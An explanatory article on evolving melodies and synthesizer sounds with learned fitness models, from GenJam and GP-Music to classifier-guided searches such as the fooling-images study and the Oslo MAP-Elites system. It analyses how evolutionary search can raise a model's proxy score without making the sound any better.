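# Evolving sounds and music with a learned fitness model, and how the search can game it

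## How sounds and music are evolved, and why a model replaces the listener

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps those with the best scores. Since the early 1990s researchers have used such algorithms to produce melodies, jazz solos, drum rhythms and synthesizer sounds. The score, called fitness, is hard to obtain because no instrument measures whether a melody is good. Many systems have therefore relied on a person to listen to the candidates and rate them, which is slow. A fitness model, a machine-learned model whose output serves as fitness, can instead rate thousands of sounds in the time a person needs for a handful. But the search then optimises the model's output, which can rise while the sound gets no better or gets worse.

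### One turn of the loop

Most evolutionary algorithms score the candidates, select among them, vary the survivors, and repeat. Fernández and Vico (2014) describe this pattern in their survey, *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition*. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose a designer wants a soft, flute-like note from a synthesizer with three settings, each from 0 to 1. Brightness controls how much high-frequency sound gets through a filter, attack controls how slowly the note swells, and noise controls how much hiss is in the mix. The encoding, meaning the data that evolution alters, is a list of these three numbers. The computer draws four such lists at random (A to D below), and the synthesizer renders each one as a one-second sound. A listener or a model then scores the four sounds.

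| Patch | Brightness | Attack | Noise | Score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.22 | discarded |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.61 | kept as a parent |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.15 | discarded |
| D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.48 | kept as a parent |
| E | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | new |
| F | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.58 | new |

Selection keeps B and D, and variation makes two new patches from them. E takes its brightness and attack from B and its noise from D, and a random change (a mutation) lowers the noise from 0.35 to 0.10. F takes its brightness and attack from D and its noise from B, and a mutation shortens the attack from 0.70 to 0.55. The second generation is B, D, E and F. Its best score is 0.70, up from 0.61, and its average is 0.59, up from 0.37.

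Nothing in this procedure is specific to flutes. The settings change at random, and only the scores determine which changes are kept. Some real systems copy each candidate in proportion to its fitness, while others compare small groups of candidates and copy the fittest from each. In all of them, selection makes the candidates more alike, and variation has to restore the differences.

### What evolution alters

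The choice of encoding determines which sounds the search can reach. Loughran and O'Neill (2020), in *Evolutionary music*, treat it as one of three decisions to make at the start, along with what kind of music is wanted and how to measure fitness.

The most direct encoding is a sequence of notes. GenJam, a program by John Biles that improvises jazz solos, stores one measure of music as eight numbers from 0 to 15, one for each eighth note. Biles explains in *Life with GenJam* that 0 means a rest, 15 means "hold the previous note", and 1 to 14 pick a note from a scale that fits the current chord. That allows slightly fewer than 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different measures. With this encoding, GenJam cannot play a note that clashes with the harmony or a rhythm finer than eighth notes.

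Evolution can also work on programs that transform melodies. Spector and Alpern built a system like this in the mid-1990s. Each candidate was a small program assembled from 13 functions. It took a four-measure jazz melody, written as a list of 64 numbers, and returned a new four-measure melody in reply.

The obvious way to encode a single sound is as the settings of a synthesizer, as in the example above. In *Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming*, Cherep, Singh and Shand (2024) evolve 78 settings, which cover the oscillators, a noise generator, and the envelopes that shape loudness and pitch over time. They also tried synthesizers with between 18 and 130 settings. The one with 78 did best, being flexible enough to make varied sounds and still easy enough to optimise. A person can open the evolved settings in the synthesizer and adjust them by hand.

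A more open-ended approach is to evolve the sound generator itself. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026) evolve a network that combines simple waves (sine, square, triangle, sawtooth) into more complex ones, together with a graph of audio processing units that filters and mixes them. Both start almost empty, and mutations add nodes and connections. Because time is one of the network's inputs, the same encoding can produce a sound lasting half a second or ten seconds. But this freedom also means that nothing biases the search towards recognisable sounds, so it often needs very many evaluations to find good ones.

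Finally, the search can use a generative neural network already trained to produce audio. The network turns a vector in its "latent space" (a list of numbers) into a sound, and evolution alters the vector. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, count this among the field's more recent directions.

### GenJam and its mentor

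GenJam is the best-known case of interactive evolution, in which a person supplies the fitness by listening and choosing. It keeps a population of 64 measures and another of 48 phrases, each made of four of those measures. While GenJam improvises over a rhythm section, a human "mentor" can type *g* for good or *b* for bad. Each *g* adds one to the fitness of both the measure and the phrase then playing, and each *b* subtracts one. Because people need a moment to react, Biles delayed the window for measures by two beats and the window for phrases by a full measure. He had first tried separate keys for measures and phrases, but dropped them because mentors could not decide fast enough which one they were judging.

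GenJam breeds through small tournaments, drawing four individuals at random and taking the two fittest as parents. It cuts the parents' codes at one point, swaps the tails to make two children, mutates one child, and replaces the two losers with the children. Each generation replaces half of each population. The mutations are devices that a composer would recognise, such as transposing a measure or playing it backwards. An ordinary genetic algorithm can use tiny random changes because it runs through large populations for many generations. A human listener has no time for that, so each change has to make an audible difference.

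Biles informally tested how much the mentor contributes. In 1994 he let GenJam breed for dozens of generations with no feedback, and the soloists ended up little better than they began. He repeated the test about five years later, after improving the mutations and the way GenJam creates its first measures. This time the untrained soloists sounded decent, though they seldom produced the really good moments of a well-trained one. When mentors deliberately trained soloists to sound bad, the playing got steadily worse, so the feedback does steer the search. But the repeat test without feedback shows that pleasant output is weak evidence of a good fitness signal, since the encoding and mutations can produce much of that pleasantness on their own.

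### The listening bottleneck

Biles calls the need to hear everything the "fitness bottleneck", and it is worse for sound than for pictures. Keup (2011) notes in *Computer Music Composition using Crowdsourcing and Genetic Algorithms* that a person can look at four images side by side but must hear four song excerpts one after another, and has mostly forgotten the first by the end of the fourth. Critical listening also takes more concentration than most people are used to giving. Even professional music teachers had trouble giving the constant stream of opinions that GenJam required. The material is also often unpleasant, especially early on. Jónsson and colleagues recall that in experiments with interactive evolution, a long series of taxing sounds quickly tired the listener.

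Even a modest search takes hours if a person has to rate every clip. For example, 100 candidates in each of 30 generations make 3,000 clips. If each clip lasts eight seconds, playback alone takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the listener needs another four seconds to rate each one, a single run, which may not work, takes ten hours.

Automatic searches are usually far larger than that. *Instrumental* (Bogdan, 2026) describes a program that evaluates 10,000 synthesizer patches in 18 seconds. Each evaluation renders the patch at three pitches. If each note lasts about 150 milliseconds, as in the original recording, a person would need 75 minutes just to hear them all. Jónsson and colleagues did ten main runs of 300,000 iterations each, apparently with one half-second sound per iteration. Playing every sound from one run would take nearly 42 hours, or about 290 hours if the listener also took three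 seconds to judge each sound.

Fernández and Vico list several attempts to reduce the listener's work while still relying on human judgement. One system grouped similar melodies and asked the user to rate only the most typical member of each group. Another played the user only a tenth of the candidates. Others first used simple rules to filter out the worst material. All of these methods get more use out of each judgement, but one person can still give only about as many judgements as before.

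DarwinTunes, an experiment run from Imperial College London, instead shared the work among thousands of people. It kept a population of 100 loops of music, each eight seconds long. According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), a press release on the study, visitors to a website heard the loops in batches of 20 and gave each one of five grades, from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". The program paired up the ten best loops in each batch and bred 20 new ones from them to replace the old batch. In a separate test, listeners who did not know a loop's age preferred the later generations. Their ratings played no part in the selection, so they provide a separate check on the result.

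MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, found that the loops quickly turned into music, with pleasing chords and rhythms, but that evolution then slowed. They attributed most of the standstill to a loss of fidelity in transmission: the offspring of well-liked loops no longer reliably inherited what people had liked about them, a problem that more listeners would not necessarily have fixed.

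The experiment ran for 2,513 generations with 6,931 volunteer raters. At 20 loops a generation, they rated about 50,000 loops, or 112 hours of sound if each was heard only once. That is still only about a sixth of the evaluations in a single run by Jónsson and colleagues. Using a crowd also doesn't guarantee better music. Keup trained one copy of a composing algorithm with a crowd and another with a small group. The crowd's pieces scored slightly higher, but with so few evaluators the difference was not statistically significant.

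### Taking the listener out

If nobody is going to listen to every candidate, a program has to compute the fitness. The oldest way is to write down rules. Luo and Reiss (2025), in *Procedural Music Generation Systems in Games*, describe a formula that checks whether a melody turns back by a step around each large leap, which tends to make the line sound smooth. A typical hand-written fitness function is a weighted sum of such features. Anyone can read it and see why a melody scored well, but it covers only what its designer thought to write down. Johnson (2016), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, points out that a fixed measure will never favour a work that is creative in a way the measure does not capture, whereas a human listener can reward a surprise.

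The second option is to measure fitness as distance to a given sound. Bogdan's program takes a recording of a synthesizer and searches for the settings that reproduce it. Its fitness function compares each candidate's spectrum, which is how the sound's energy spreads over the frequencies, with the recording's. The designer does not have to define what makes a sound good but does need a recording to begin with, so the method suits copying a sound better than finding a new one.

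A fitness model learns its standard from examples, such as existing melodies, labelled recordings or listeners' ratings, and then scores new sounds. Jónsson and colleagues use a classifier that recognises 521 kinds of sound, and the fitness is its confidence that a candidate is, say, a banjo. Cherep and colleagues type in a description, and a model scores how well each sound matches it. Neither search needs a formula for "banjo" or a recording to imitate. Biles also tried training a neural network to replace the mentor in GenJam, without success.

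The last two options overlap, because a learned model can also do the comparing. *Synth-JEPA* (2026), like Bogdan's system, searches for the synthesizer settings that would produce a given sound. It uses only a candidate's settings to predict how close the result would be to that sound, so it renders no audio during the search. The paper notes that with earlier shortcuts of this kind, the quality of the search depends on how accurate the learned stand-in is.

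The target is what the designer wants from the sound, such as a patch that people hear as a soft flute or a solo that a jazz listener enjoys. The proxy score is the fitness model's output, used as a stand-in for the target. If a model supplied the scores in the table above, then patch E's 0.70 is a proxy score, and we still don't know whether E sounds like a flute.

A system's scores can differ from people's preferences even when people write the criteria themselves. Loughran and O'Neill report that in Spector and Alpern's first system, which scored melodies by hand-picked criteria, the highest-scoring melodies were not the ones its designers liked most. A learned model's criteria are harder to inspect. Because the model was trained on a limited set of examples, it may give high scores to features that merely accompanied good sounds in those examples, and it may score unfamiliar sounds wrongly.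 Evolution keeps the highest-scoring sounds even when their scores are wrong.

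## Fitness models trained on melodies and on listeners' ratings

In the early 1990s, researchers began to replace the human listener with a fitness model, which older papers usually call a critic. Their systems evolved short melodies, sometimes a single measure long, and scored them with small neural networks trained on at most a few hundred examples. The designers of these systems already had to decide what a model should learn from.

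### What a model can learn from

A designer can train the fitness model on existing music, so that its output measures how closely a candidate resembles that music. Or the designer can ask people to rate candidates and train the model to predict their ratings.

Training a fitness model to score resemblance to existing music, such as hymns or jazz solos, requires no listener ratings. The model can learn which intervals and rhythms are common in that music and give low scores to random notes. But it cannot distinguish a good surprise from a mess, since both are unlike the examples. A collection of good melodies also contains no bad ones, so the designer has to supply some, and the model learns only what separates the collection from those particular bad melodies. A candidate that is bad in some other way may still score well.

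A model trained on listeners' ratings can learn from the candidates the search produces, including the ugly ones. It can prefer a melody that resembles nothing in the repertoire if the raters liked similar candidates. But someone has to listen to every training example, so the training set is small and often reflects one person's taste. The model also scores melodies unlike anything the raters heard, and their ratings have little influence on those scores.

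When evolution under such a model produces poor music, the model may have learned too little to guide the search. In that case, its ratings will also be inaccurate for ordinary melodies that the designer held back from training. Or the model may rate ordinary melodies accurately, but the search has exploited it by finding odd ones that it overrates. Telling these apart requires testing the model on held-back melodies and having a listener judge the evolved ones. Few of the early projects reported both.

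### Hymns from a handful of fragments

Gibson and Byrne (1991), in *NEUROGEN, musical composition using genetic algorithms and cooperating neural networks*, aimed to compose short four-part pieces in the style of traditional hymns. Several networks learned from example fragments supplied by the user, and a genetic algorithm evolved new fragments that the networks scored together. According to a 2004 conference tutorial by Biles, NEUROGEN first evolved a rhythm, scored by one network. It then added pitches, scored by two more networks, one for the intervals between notes and one for the structure. A simple set of rules supplied the harmony.

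Gibson and Byrne considered the networks a success, but the compositions they cited are weak evidence for this. Few things would spoil a hymn as much as clashing harmony, and NEUROGEN's harmony came from rules, not from the networks.

### A critic trained on Charlie Parker

Spector and Alpern evolved programs that answer one jazz phrase (the "call") with another (the "response"). They first scored the programs' fitness with five rules based on a jazz textbook, such as a balance between familiar and new notes. In *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, Spector and Alpern (1995) replaced the rules with a neural network that had 192 inputs, a middle layer of 96 units and two outputs. According to Spector's project page, they trained the network on a small set of melodies by the saxophonist Charlie Parker, and the programs now answered a one-measure call with a one-measure response.

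According to W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, each evolved program worked on 96 numbered memory cells. The network had twice as many inputs, 192, so they presumably held a call and a response side by side. Such a network has more than 18,000 adjustable connection weights, which is a large number to fit to a small set of melodies.

Spector and Alpern also made the encoding less restrictive. Their earlier programs were built from operations that musicians use to develop a melody, such as turning it upside down or playing it backwards, so the output was almost always something like a melody. The new programs used generic instructions that added or compared two numbers, repeated a step, or copied a block of cells from the call or from a stored melody. These programs could fill their cells with almost anything, so the critic had far more to rule out. The time grid also seems to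 have become finer, since each measure now had 96 cells instead of 16 numbers.

For example, the program that evolved under the network alone responded to the first measure of Parker's "Billie's Bounce" with a run of several times as many notes as Parker's measure. Spector and Alpern then combined the network with rules into a hybrid critic. The program that evolved under this critic responded to the same measure with a handful of notes, close to Parker's density, and its response to "My Little Suede Shoes" was similarly sparse. Biles reports that the hybrid worked best of the three critics.

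Even so, as with the rule-based version, the high-scoring music did not appeal artistically to its author, according to the paper's entry in Langdon's bibliography. This result fits how Spector and Alpern framed the project. They wanted to judge the system separately from the art, so they treated the critic as a replaceable part supplied by the user. On that view, the search has still succeeded when a high-scoring program sounds bad, because the fault is in the critic.

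The crowded response looks like exploitation. A critic that had learned Parker's habits should have given a low score to a measure so much busier than his, yet the search chose it. But the network may also have misjudged plain bebop, because it had so little training data. Only a test on Parker measures from outside the training set could show whether it did. The hybrid's success is easier to explain. A written limit on novelty or large skips applies to every possible measure, including those the network could not learn about from the training melodies.

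### Error as a source of creativity

A later system, *GGA-MG* (2020), deals with the problem of contrast more deliberately. It uses one genetic algorithm to evolve melodies towards a set of human tunes, and keeps the melodies produced along the way as training data. These range from bad to good, and each has a score for its similarity to the human tunes. An LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads the notes in order, learns to predict the scores. A second genetic algorithm then maximises the LSTM's output. Because the bad examples also come from evolution, they are probably closer to what the second search will produce than purely random notes would be.

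The resulting melodies were more than 70 per cent similar to human ones. But the network had learned to predict this same similarity, so the figure shows that the search worked as designed and is only weak evidence that anyone would enjoy the tunes.

The paper also counts the network's error as a source of creativity. This is reasonable if the errors are random, since they would occasionally let through a melody that a strict comparison would reject. But evolution keeps only the errors that raise the score, whether or not they make the music more interesting.

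### Why GenJam's network failed

GenJam seemed well suited to a rating model because every training session with a mentor produced a population of measures and phrases with fitness values. Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA* (interactive genetic algorithm), trained a network on such data so that mentors would have less to listen to. They used cascade correlation, which starts with a minimal network and adds units one at a time during training, but they report that the approach failed.

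In the 2004 tutorial, Biles listed common problems with neural networks as fitness functions: they seldom generalise beyond their training examples, their input features miss the essence of the music, and they ignore context. Context matters particularly in GenJam, where the same stored measure becomes different notes over different chords and sounds different depending on what came before it. A mentor could reasonably press *g* for a measure in one place and *b* for the same measure in another, and a network that receives only the measure cannot learn when each rating applies.

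The network simply seems to have learned too little. It could not rank ordinary measures, which is enough to explain the poor solos.

Biles removed explicit fitness from a later, autonomous version of GenJam. This version starts with 16 four-measure phrases from a published collection of jazz licks and crosses them in ways that keep the melodic line smooth. He reasoned that if the starting phrases and the crossing are good enough, the results don't need testing. This avoids a faulty fitness measure, but the solos depend on the quality of the licks, and the program has no way to search for something better.

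*Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) describes a later attempt with newer networks. The system is modelled on GenJam, with recurrent networks in place of the mentor. After sessions with human participants, the researchers concluded that the networks could play the mentor's role effectively but "still suffer in many areas".

### GP-Music's automatic rater

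*GP-Music* (Johanson and Poli, 1998) evolves much simpler melodies, made of rests and notes of equal length. Each candidate is a small program that joins short sequences, repeats them, shifts them up or plays them backwards. A user rates each melody from 1 to 100. Ten generations of 20 candidates produced pleasant tunes.

They then trained a neural network on a user's ratings and used it to rate melodies in larger runs, with up to 500 candidates over 50 generations, or 25,000 ratings, 125 times as many as in the user's run. The best melodies from these runs were pleasant, but generally not as nice as those from the runs with a human rater.

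Thomas Arnold described the network in more detail in a seminar talk at TU Darmstadt in 2012–13. Each note enters as a number, and each unit in the first layer combines a few neighbouring notes. Two further layers combine those results, and an output unit turns them into a rating. All the units in a layer share one set of weights, so the network can score melodies of any length with the same weights. Johanson and Poli trained the network on 100 of the 200 ratings from a long session and tested it on the other 100. Its average error was 7.16 points, which they regarded as a success.

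Whether an error of 7 points is good depends on how widely the ratings were spread. If the user had spread them evenly from 1 to 100, a model that always predicted 50 would be off by about 25 points on average, and an error of 7 would be impressive. If most ratings were within roughly ten points of the average, a model that always predicted the average would do about as well as the network.

The test also covered only the kind of melody the user had heard in that session. A run of 25,000 scorings can move far from those melodies. Arnold reports that the automatic runs gave mixed results and that longer runs were not consistently better.

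That last result fits either kind of failure. The search may have found melodies that the network overrated, or the surviving melodies may have become so close in quality that a network with an error of 7 points could no longer rank them, and the remaining generations changed little of importance. To find out, the researchers could have asked the user to rate the winners of short and long runs without knowing which were which. With longer runs, the user's ratings would fall while the network's scores rose if the search was exploiting the network's errors, but would level off if the network could just no longer rank the melodies.

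GP-Music also let the user compare melodies in pairs, choosing from five answers between "A is much better" and "B is much better", and computed ratings from the results. Many people find comparing two melodies easier than giving each a number. But the user had to compare every melody with every other, so 20 melodies required 190 comparisons instead of 20 ratings. Biles notes that networks trained on the direct ratings "worked less badly" than those trained on comparisons.

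### Ratings of deliberately bad melodies

A rating model needs training examples of bad music as well as good. In *Evolutionary Composition of Music with Learned Melody Evaluation* (2006), Klinger and Rudolph trained theirs on one person's ratings of 205 melodies: 45 well-known tunes, 136 candidates saved from interactive evolution, and 24 exceptionally ugly melodies.

Klinger and Rudolph computed 42 features of each melody, such as the share of notes that belong to the current chord and the share of strong beats that fall on a rest. Their models received these features instead of the notes. They compared neural networks with decision trees, which reach a rating through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

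The larger network, with 35 units in its middle layer, fitted the training ratings almost perfectly but did poorly on ten other melodies. Klinger and Rudolph suspected overfitting, meaning that the network had memorised its examples without learning what they had in common. This is plausible, because the network had about 1,500 weights for 205 melodies.

A decision tree with five grades of quality seemed to do best on the same ten melodies. Trees also have the advantage of being readable. Klinger and Rudolph print a small one that grades melodies only as good or bad. Its first two questions reject about 70 per cent of the training melodies as bad because they seldom repeat a four-note rhythm and their range of note lengths is not very wide.

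Several short paths through the same tree lead to "good", so a search may need to meet only a few conditions to get the top score, however the melody sounds otherwise. A neural network may have such shortcuts too, but nobody can find them by reading its weights.

Klinger and Rudolph thought the melodies evolved with the five-grade tree sounded pleasant after only 20 generations. They did not test the melodies on other listeners, and they noted that a better training set would need more melodies and more raters. Recent rating models such as Audiobox Aesthetics, which Meta released in 2025, are trained on far more ratings.

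Another way around the shortage is to use existing data on what the public likes. *A Corpus-Based Hybrid Approach to Music Analysis and Composition* (2007) describes networks that predicted the popularity of 992 pieces with 87.85 per cent accuracy. Their inputs were statistics based on Zipf's law, a pattern in which the most common event occurs about twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on. The researchers then used such networks as critics, assuming that popular music is also beautiful. Human testers found the evolved music pleasing. But the accuracy figure is for finished pieces by human composers, so it doesn't measure how often the network would misjudge a candidate halfway through an evolutionary run.

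### A recurrent network that learns ratings

Farzaneh and Mahdian Toroghi (2019), in *Melody Generation using an Interactive Evolutionary Algorithm*, used resemblance and ratings one after the other. They first needed melodies for people to rate, and evolved them from random notes towards a database of 200 European tunes. The fitness of a melody in this first phase was

N₂ + 10 N₃ + 100 N₄

where N₂, N₃ and N₄ count its two-note, three-note and four-note fragments that also occur in the database. For example, a melody with twelve matching pairs, five matching triples and two matching groups of four scores 12 + 50 + 200 = 262. Long matches dominate, and this makes copying pay. A melody of 30 notes, the length they used, contains 29 pairs, 28 triples and 27 groups of four, so the highest possible score is 29 + 280 + 2,700 = 3,009. Thirty consecutive notes from any tune in the database would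 earn it.

People rated the melodies that this search generated, from the random early ones to the polished late ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes each melody both forwards and backwards, learned to predict the average rating. In the final phase, a genetic algorithm with a population of 20 ran for 500 iterations, using the network's output as its fitness. If it scored the whole population each time, it made about 10,000 scorings.

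The network also made the search faster. In the first phase the program had to compare each melody with the whole database, which took longer as melodies grew. With the network, the running time stayed almost constant.

In this system's listening test, twenty people rated twelve melodies from 0 to 100, six from the first phase and six from the last. Farzaneh and Mahdian Toroghi describe the results as pleasurable and consistent. However, with only six melodies from each phase, one or two that happened to be good could shift the comparison. The test also included no human-made or random melodies, so there is no reference point for judging what a given rating means.

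These results do not suggest that the search exploited the network, but they are not strong evidence that it didn't. Farzaneh and Mahdian Toroghi do not report how many melodies people rated for training, or how well the network predicted ratings of melodies outside the training set. They also compare the final melodies only with those from the first phase. This comparison would not show whether listeners' opinions peaked after 100 iterations and then declined while the network's score kept rising.

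## Sound classifiers as fitness models

Johanson and Poli trained their fitness model on 100 ratings, and Klinger and Rudolph trained theirs on 205. A sound classifier, which is a network that labels recordings with classes such as "banjo" or "whistling", learns from far more examples. YAMNet, the classifier that Jónsson and colleagues use, learned from 1,574,587 ten-second excerpts of YouTube soundtracks. Because it is already trained, nobody has to rate any candidates. But its training labels only record what can be heard in each excerpt, not how typical the sound is or whether anyone likes it.

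### From confidence to fitness

A classifier first computes a raw score for every class it knows. A final step converts the raw scores into confidences between 0 and 1. One common choice for this step is the softmax, which for a class with raw score sₖ gives

confidence in class k = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and a synthesizer note gets raw scores of 3.0 for flute, 1.0 for whistle and 0.8 for siren. The formula turns these into confidences of 80, 11 and 9 per cent. To use the classifier as a fitness model, the designer picks a class and evolves sounds to maximise the classifier's confidence in it. In a search for flutes, this note would have a fitness of 0.80.

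Evolution can raise that number by increasing the flute score or by lowering the other two. If a mutation lowers the whistle score to −1.0 and the siren score to −1.2 but leaves the flute score at 3.0, the confidence in "flute" rises from 80 to 97 per cent, even though the evidence for a flute has not increased. Other classifiers use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which treats each class separately. With a flute score of 3.0, the note would get 95 per cent for flute whatever its other scores were, and a single sound could score highly in several classes.

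Neither percentage estimates how many listeners would hear a flute. Like other fitness models, a classifier can reward features that merely accompanied the right label in its training data. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* (2015) describes an example from Deep Dream, a Google tool that generates pictures from what an image classifier has learned. Its pictures of dumbbells included disembodied arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting one. A sound classifier could similarly learn to associate banjos with crowd noise.

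### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

Image researchers were the first to learn what happens when evolution maximises a classifier's confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used two networks, one that recognised handwritten digits with an error rate below 1 per cent and one that sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers evolved images for all the classes at once, keeping the best image so far for each.

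They also compared two encodings. The direct one stored each pixel's value separately. The other was a pattern-producing network, which computes each pixel's colour from its position and so tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | pattern-producing network | 200 | 99.99% |
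| Photographs | pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | pattern-producing network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images looked nothing like handwritten digits. With the photograph classifier, the pixel encoding failed for most classes, but it reached at least 99 per cent confidence in 45 of them with images that resembled television static. The pattern-producing networks did much better, with a median confidence of 88 per cent, close to what the classifier gave real photographs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a person who did not know the intended class would not have guessed it from these images.

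Still, the images shared some features with the objects they were classified as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Evolution only had to produce features that set a class apart from the other 999, and it didn't have to assemble them into a whole object. Many of the images repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. This suggests that the classifier had learned little about the overall structure of objects.

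Images that fooled the network were hardest to evolve for the dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because classes compete in the softmax. ImageNet contains many breeds, and an image that scores highly as a Japanese spaniel will usually score highly as a Blenheim spaniel too, which lowers the confidence for both. They also suggest that the network learned dogs and cats better because its training data contained so many of them.

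Their main explanation is that training teaches a classifier where to draw the borders between classes. The real photographs of a class occupy only a small part of the region inside its border, and the rest is empty. An image deep inside that region can get very high confidence even though it is far from every photograph the network has seen. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't cover the empty part because it uses more photographs of the same kind, but nothing keeps an evolutionary search near the photographs.

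Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images to breed, had already used pattern-producing networks to evolve pictures that they recognised and named, and the photograph classifier's first label was often related to the name. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would produce similar pictures, and the encoding was not the reason it didn't. The images exploited more than the quirks of one network. When the researchers showed images evolved on one photograph classifier to a second, which differed only in its random starting weights, the second gave about 64 per cent of them the same label. But both networks were more than 99 per cent confident in only about 6 per cent of the images, so much of the extreme confidence was specific to the network that had guided the search.

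### The Innovation Engine

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune then used the same combination as a creative tool called the Innovation Engine. It again evolved pattern-producing networks for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the classifier's confidence as fitness. This time they emphasised the images that people could recognise, such as the skull and butterfly that Vice mentions. A competitive university art show accepted the work and gave it an award.

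The two accounts of these similar searches are compatible. Some of the images in the fooling study also resembled their class once the viewer knew what it was. Identifying an unlabelled image is much harder than seeing a butterfly in it when told to look for one, and an artist may only need viewers to do the second. The Innovation Engine's best images are also a selection, so they are weak evidence of how often high confidence went with a recognisable picture.

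In 2016, a follow-up by Lehman, Risi and Clune, *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, tested the link between confidence and recognition with human participants. It evolved solid objects instead of flat images. Each object was rendered from six angles and the six confidences were multiplied, so it had to look right from every side. An object with 0.95 from five angles and 0.10 from the sixth, for example, has a fitness of only 0.08. The search could still raise fitness by changing things other than the object. Letting the background colour evolve raised the confidence significantly, and the paper gives the example of a classifier that recognises a fish only against blue.

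Lehman and colleagues surveyed 23 people, who answered 20 questions. Each question named a class and asked people to rank three evolved objects by how closely they resembled it. The classifier was more than 95 per cent confident in the first object and about 20 per cent confident in the second, while the third had evolved for an unrelated class. The group as a whole did not prefer the unrelated object in any question, which is good evidence that confidence is at least somewhat related to resemblance. But the questions covered only classes in which evolution had reached high confidence, and people were told what to look for. All the statistically significant differences reported were also between the unrelated object and one of the other two. It is less clear whether people saw much improvement between 20 and 95 per cent confidence, the range in which much of a search takes place.

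### One sound's way through the Oslo system

*Towards Sound Innovation Engines Using Pattern-Producing Networks and Audio Graphs* (2024), by Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues at the University of Oslo, brought the Innovation Engine to sound. The group published an extended version in June 2026. Both versions use MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The algorithm divides a space of possible solutions into cells and keeps the best solution found for each, instead of returning a single winner. It could, for example, find the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The Oslo system has one cell for each of YAMNet's 521 classes, and each cell stores its elite, the sound with the highest confidence so far in that class.

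A run begins with 50 iterations that create sounds from scratch. After that, every new sound descends from an elite, which the program picks at random, favouring productive cells. Each cell has a counter that starts at 10. If the program picks the elite of the "Sitar" cell and its offspring fails to win any cell, the Sitar counter drops by one, following a scheme the group adopted from Lehman and colleagues. The counter resets if the offspring wins a cell.

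The program copies the sitar elite's encoding and mutates the copy. It is equally likely to alter the pattern-producing network, which generates the waves, or the audio-processing graph.

Next the program renders half a second of audio. One of the network's inputs is time, which rises steadily from −1 to 1 over the length of the sound, and another is a sine wave that sets the pitch. The network can feed up to 18 signals into the graph. Some are audible waves and others are slow control signals, like the ones a musician patches into a modular synthesizer.

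YAMNet then scores the result on all 521 classes, and the program compares each score with the elite's score in the same cell. The table shows five of these comparisons, with invented numbers.

| Cell | Elite's confidence | New sound's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banjo | 0.52 | 0.61 | new sound takes the cell |
| Sitar | 0.18 | 0.22 | new sound takes the cell |
| Pop music | 0.04 | 0.05 | new sound takes the cell |
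| Echo | 0.13 | 0.03 | elite stays |
| Whistling | 0.88 | 0.01 | elite stays |

The new sound now occupies three cells, and the program may choose it as a parent from any of them. An elite can be a poor match for its cell's class. The new sound holds the "Pop music" cell only because nothing else has scored higher than 0.05 there, and the classifier is far more confident that it is a banjo.

Jónsson and colleagues measure the progress of a whole run by adding up the confidences of all the elites. This total, the QD-score, can be at most 521. In the five cells above, it rises from 1.75 to 1.89. Because it is a sum of proxy scores, it measures only how well the sounds score on YAMNet.

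### What the runs produced

In the ten main runs, each with 300,000 iterations in batches of 32 sounds, YAMNet gave high scores to the evolved sounds in most classes. The main exception was classes 214 to 276, which are musical genres such as rhythm and blues or flamenco. The low scores there are reasonable, since a half-second synthesizer sound can hardly contain a performance in one of these genres.

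The researchers repeated the runs without the processing graph, so the pattern-producing network had to generate the finished sound alone. Total confidence was lower, and the networks grew more complex, apparently to make up for the missing graph, and took longer to render. Almost all of the final elites in these runs appeared between iterations 150,000 and 250,000, whereas with the graph, the search kept finding better sounds throughout the second half of the run. The graph therefore seems to help the search find sounds that the classifier rewards and that the network can't easily produce alone.

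Another variant tested how many classes the system could reach. In the main runs, every cell was full from the first sound onwards, because any score beats an empty cell. In the variant, a sound could win only the cell of the class in which it scored highest. The sound in the table above would take only "Banjo". These runs filled 57.4 per cent of the cells on average, with a spread of 3.4 points, or about 299 of 521 classes. The other 222 or so classes were never the top label for any sound in the run. Some elites in the main runs, like the pop-music banjo, are therefore probably sounds that YAMNet would label as something else. However, the variant had fewer elites to breed from, so the main runs may have reached more than 299 classes.

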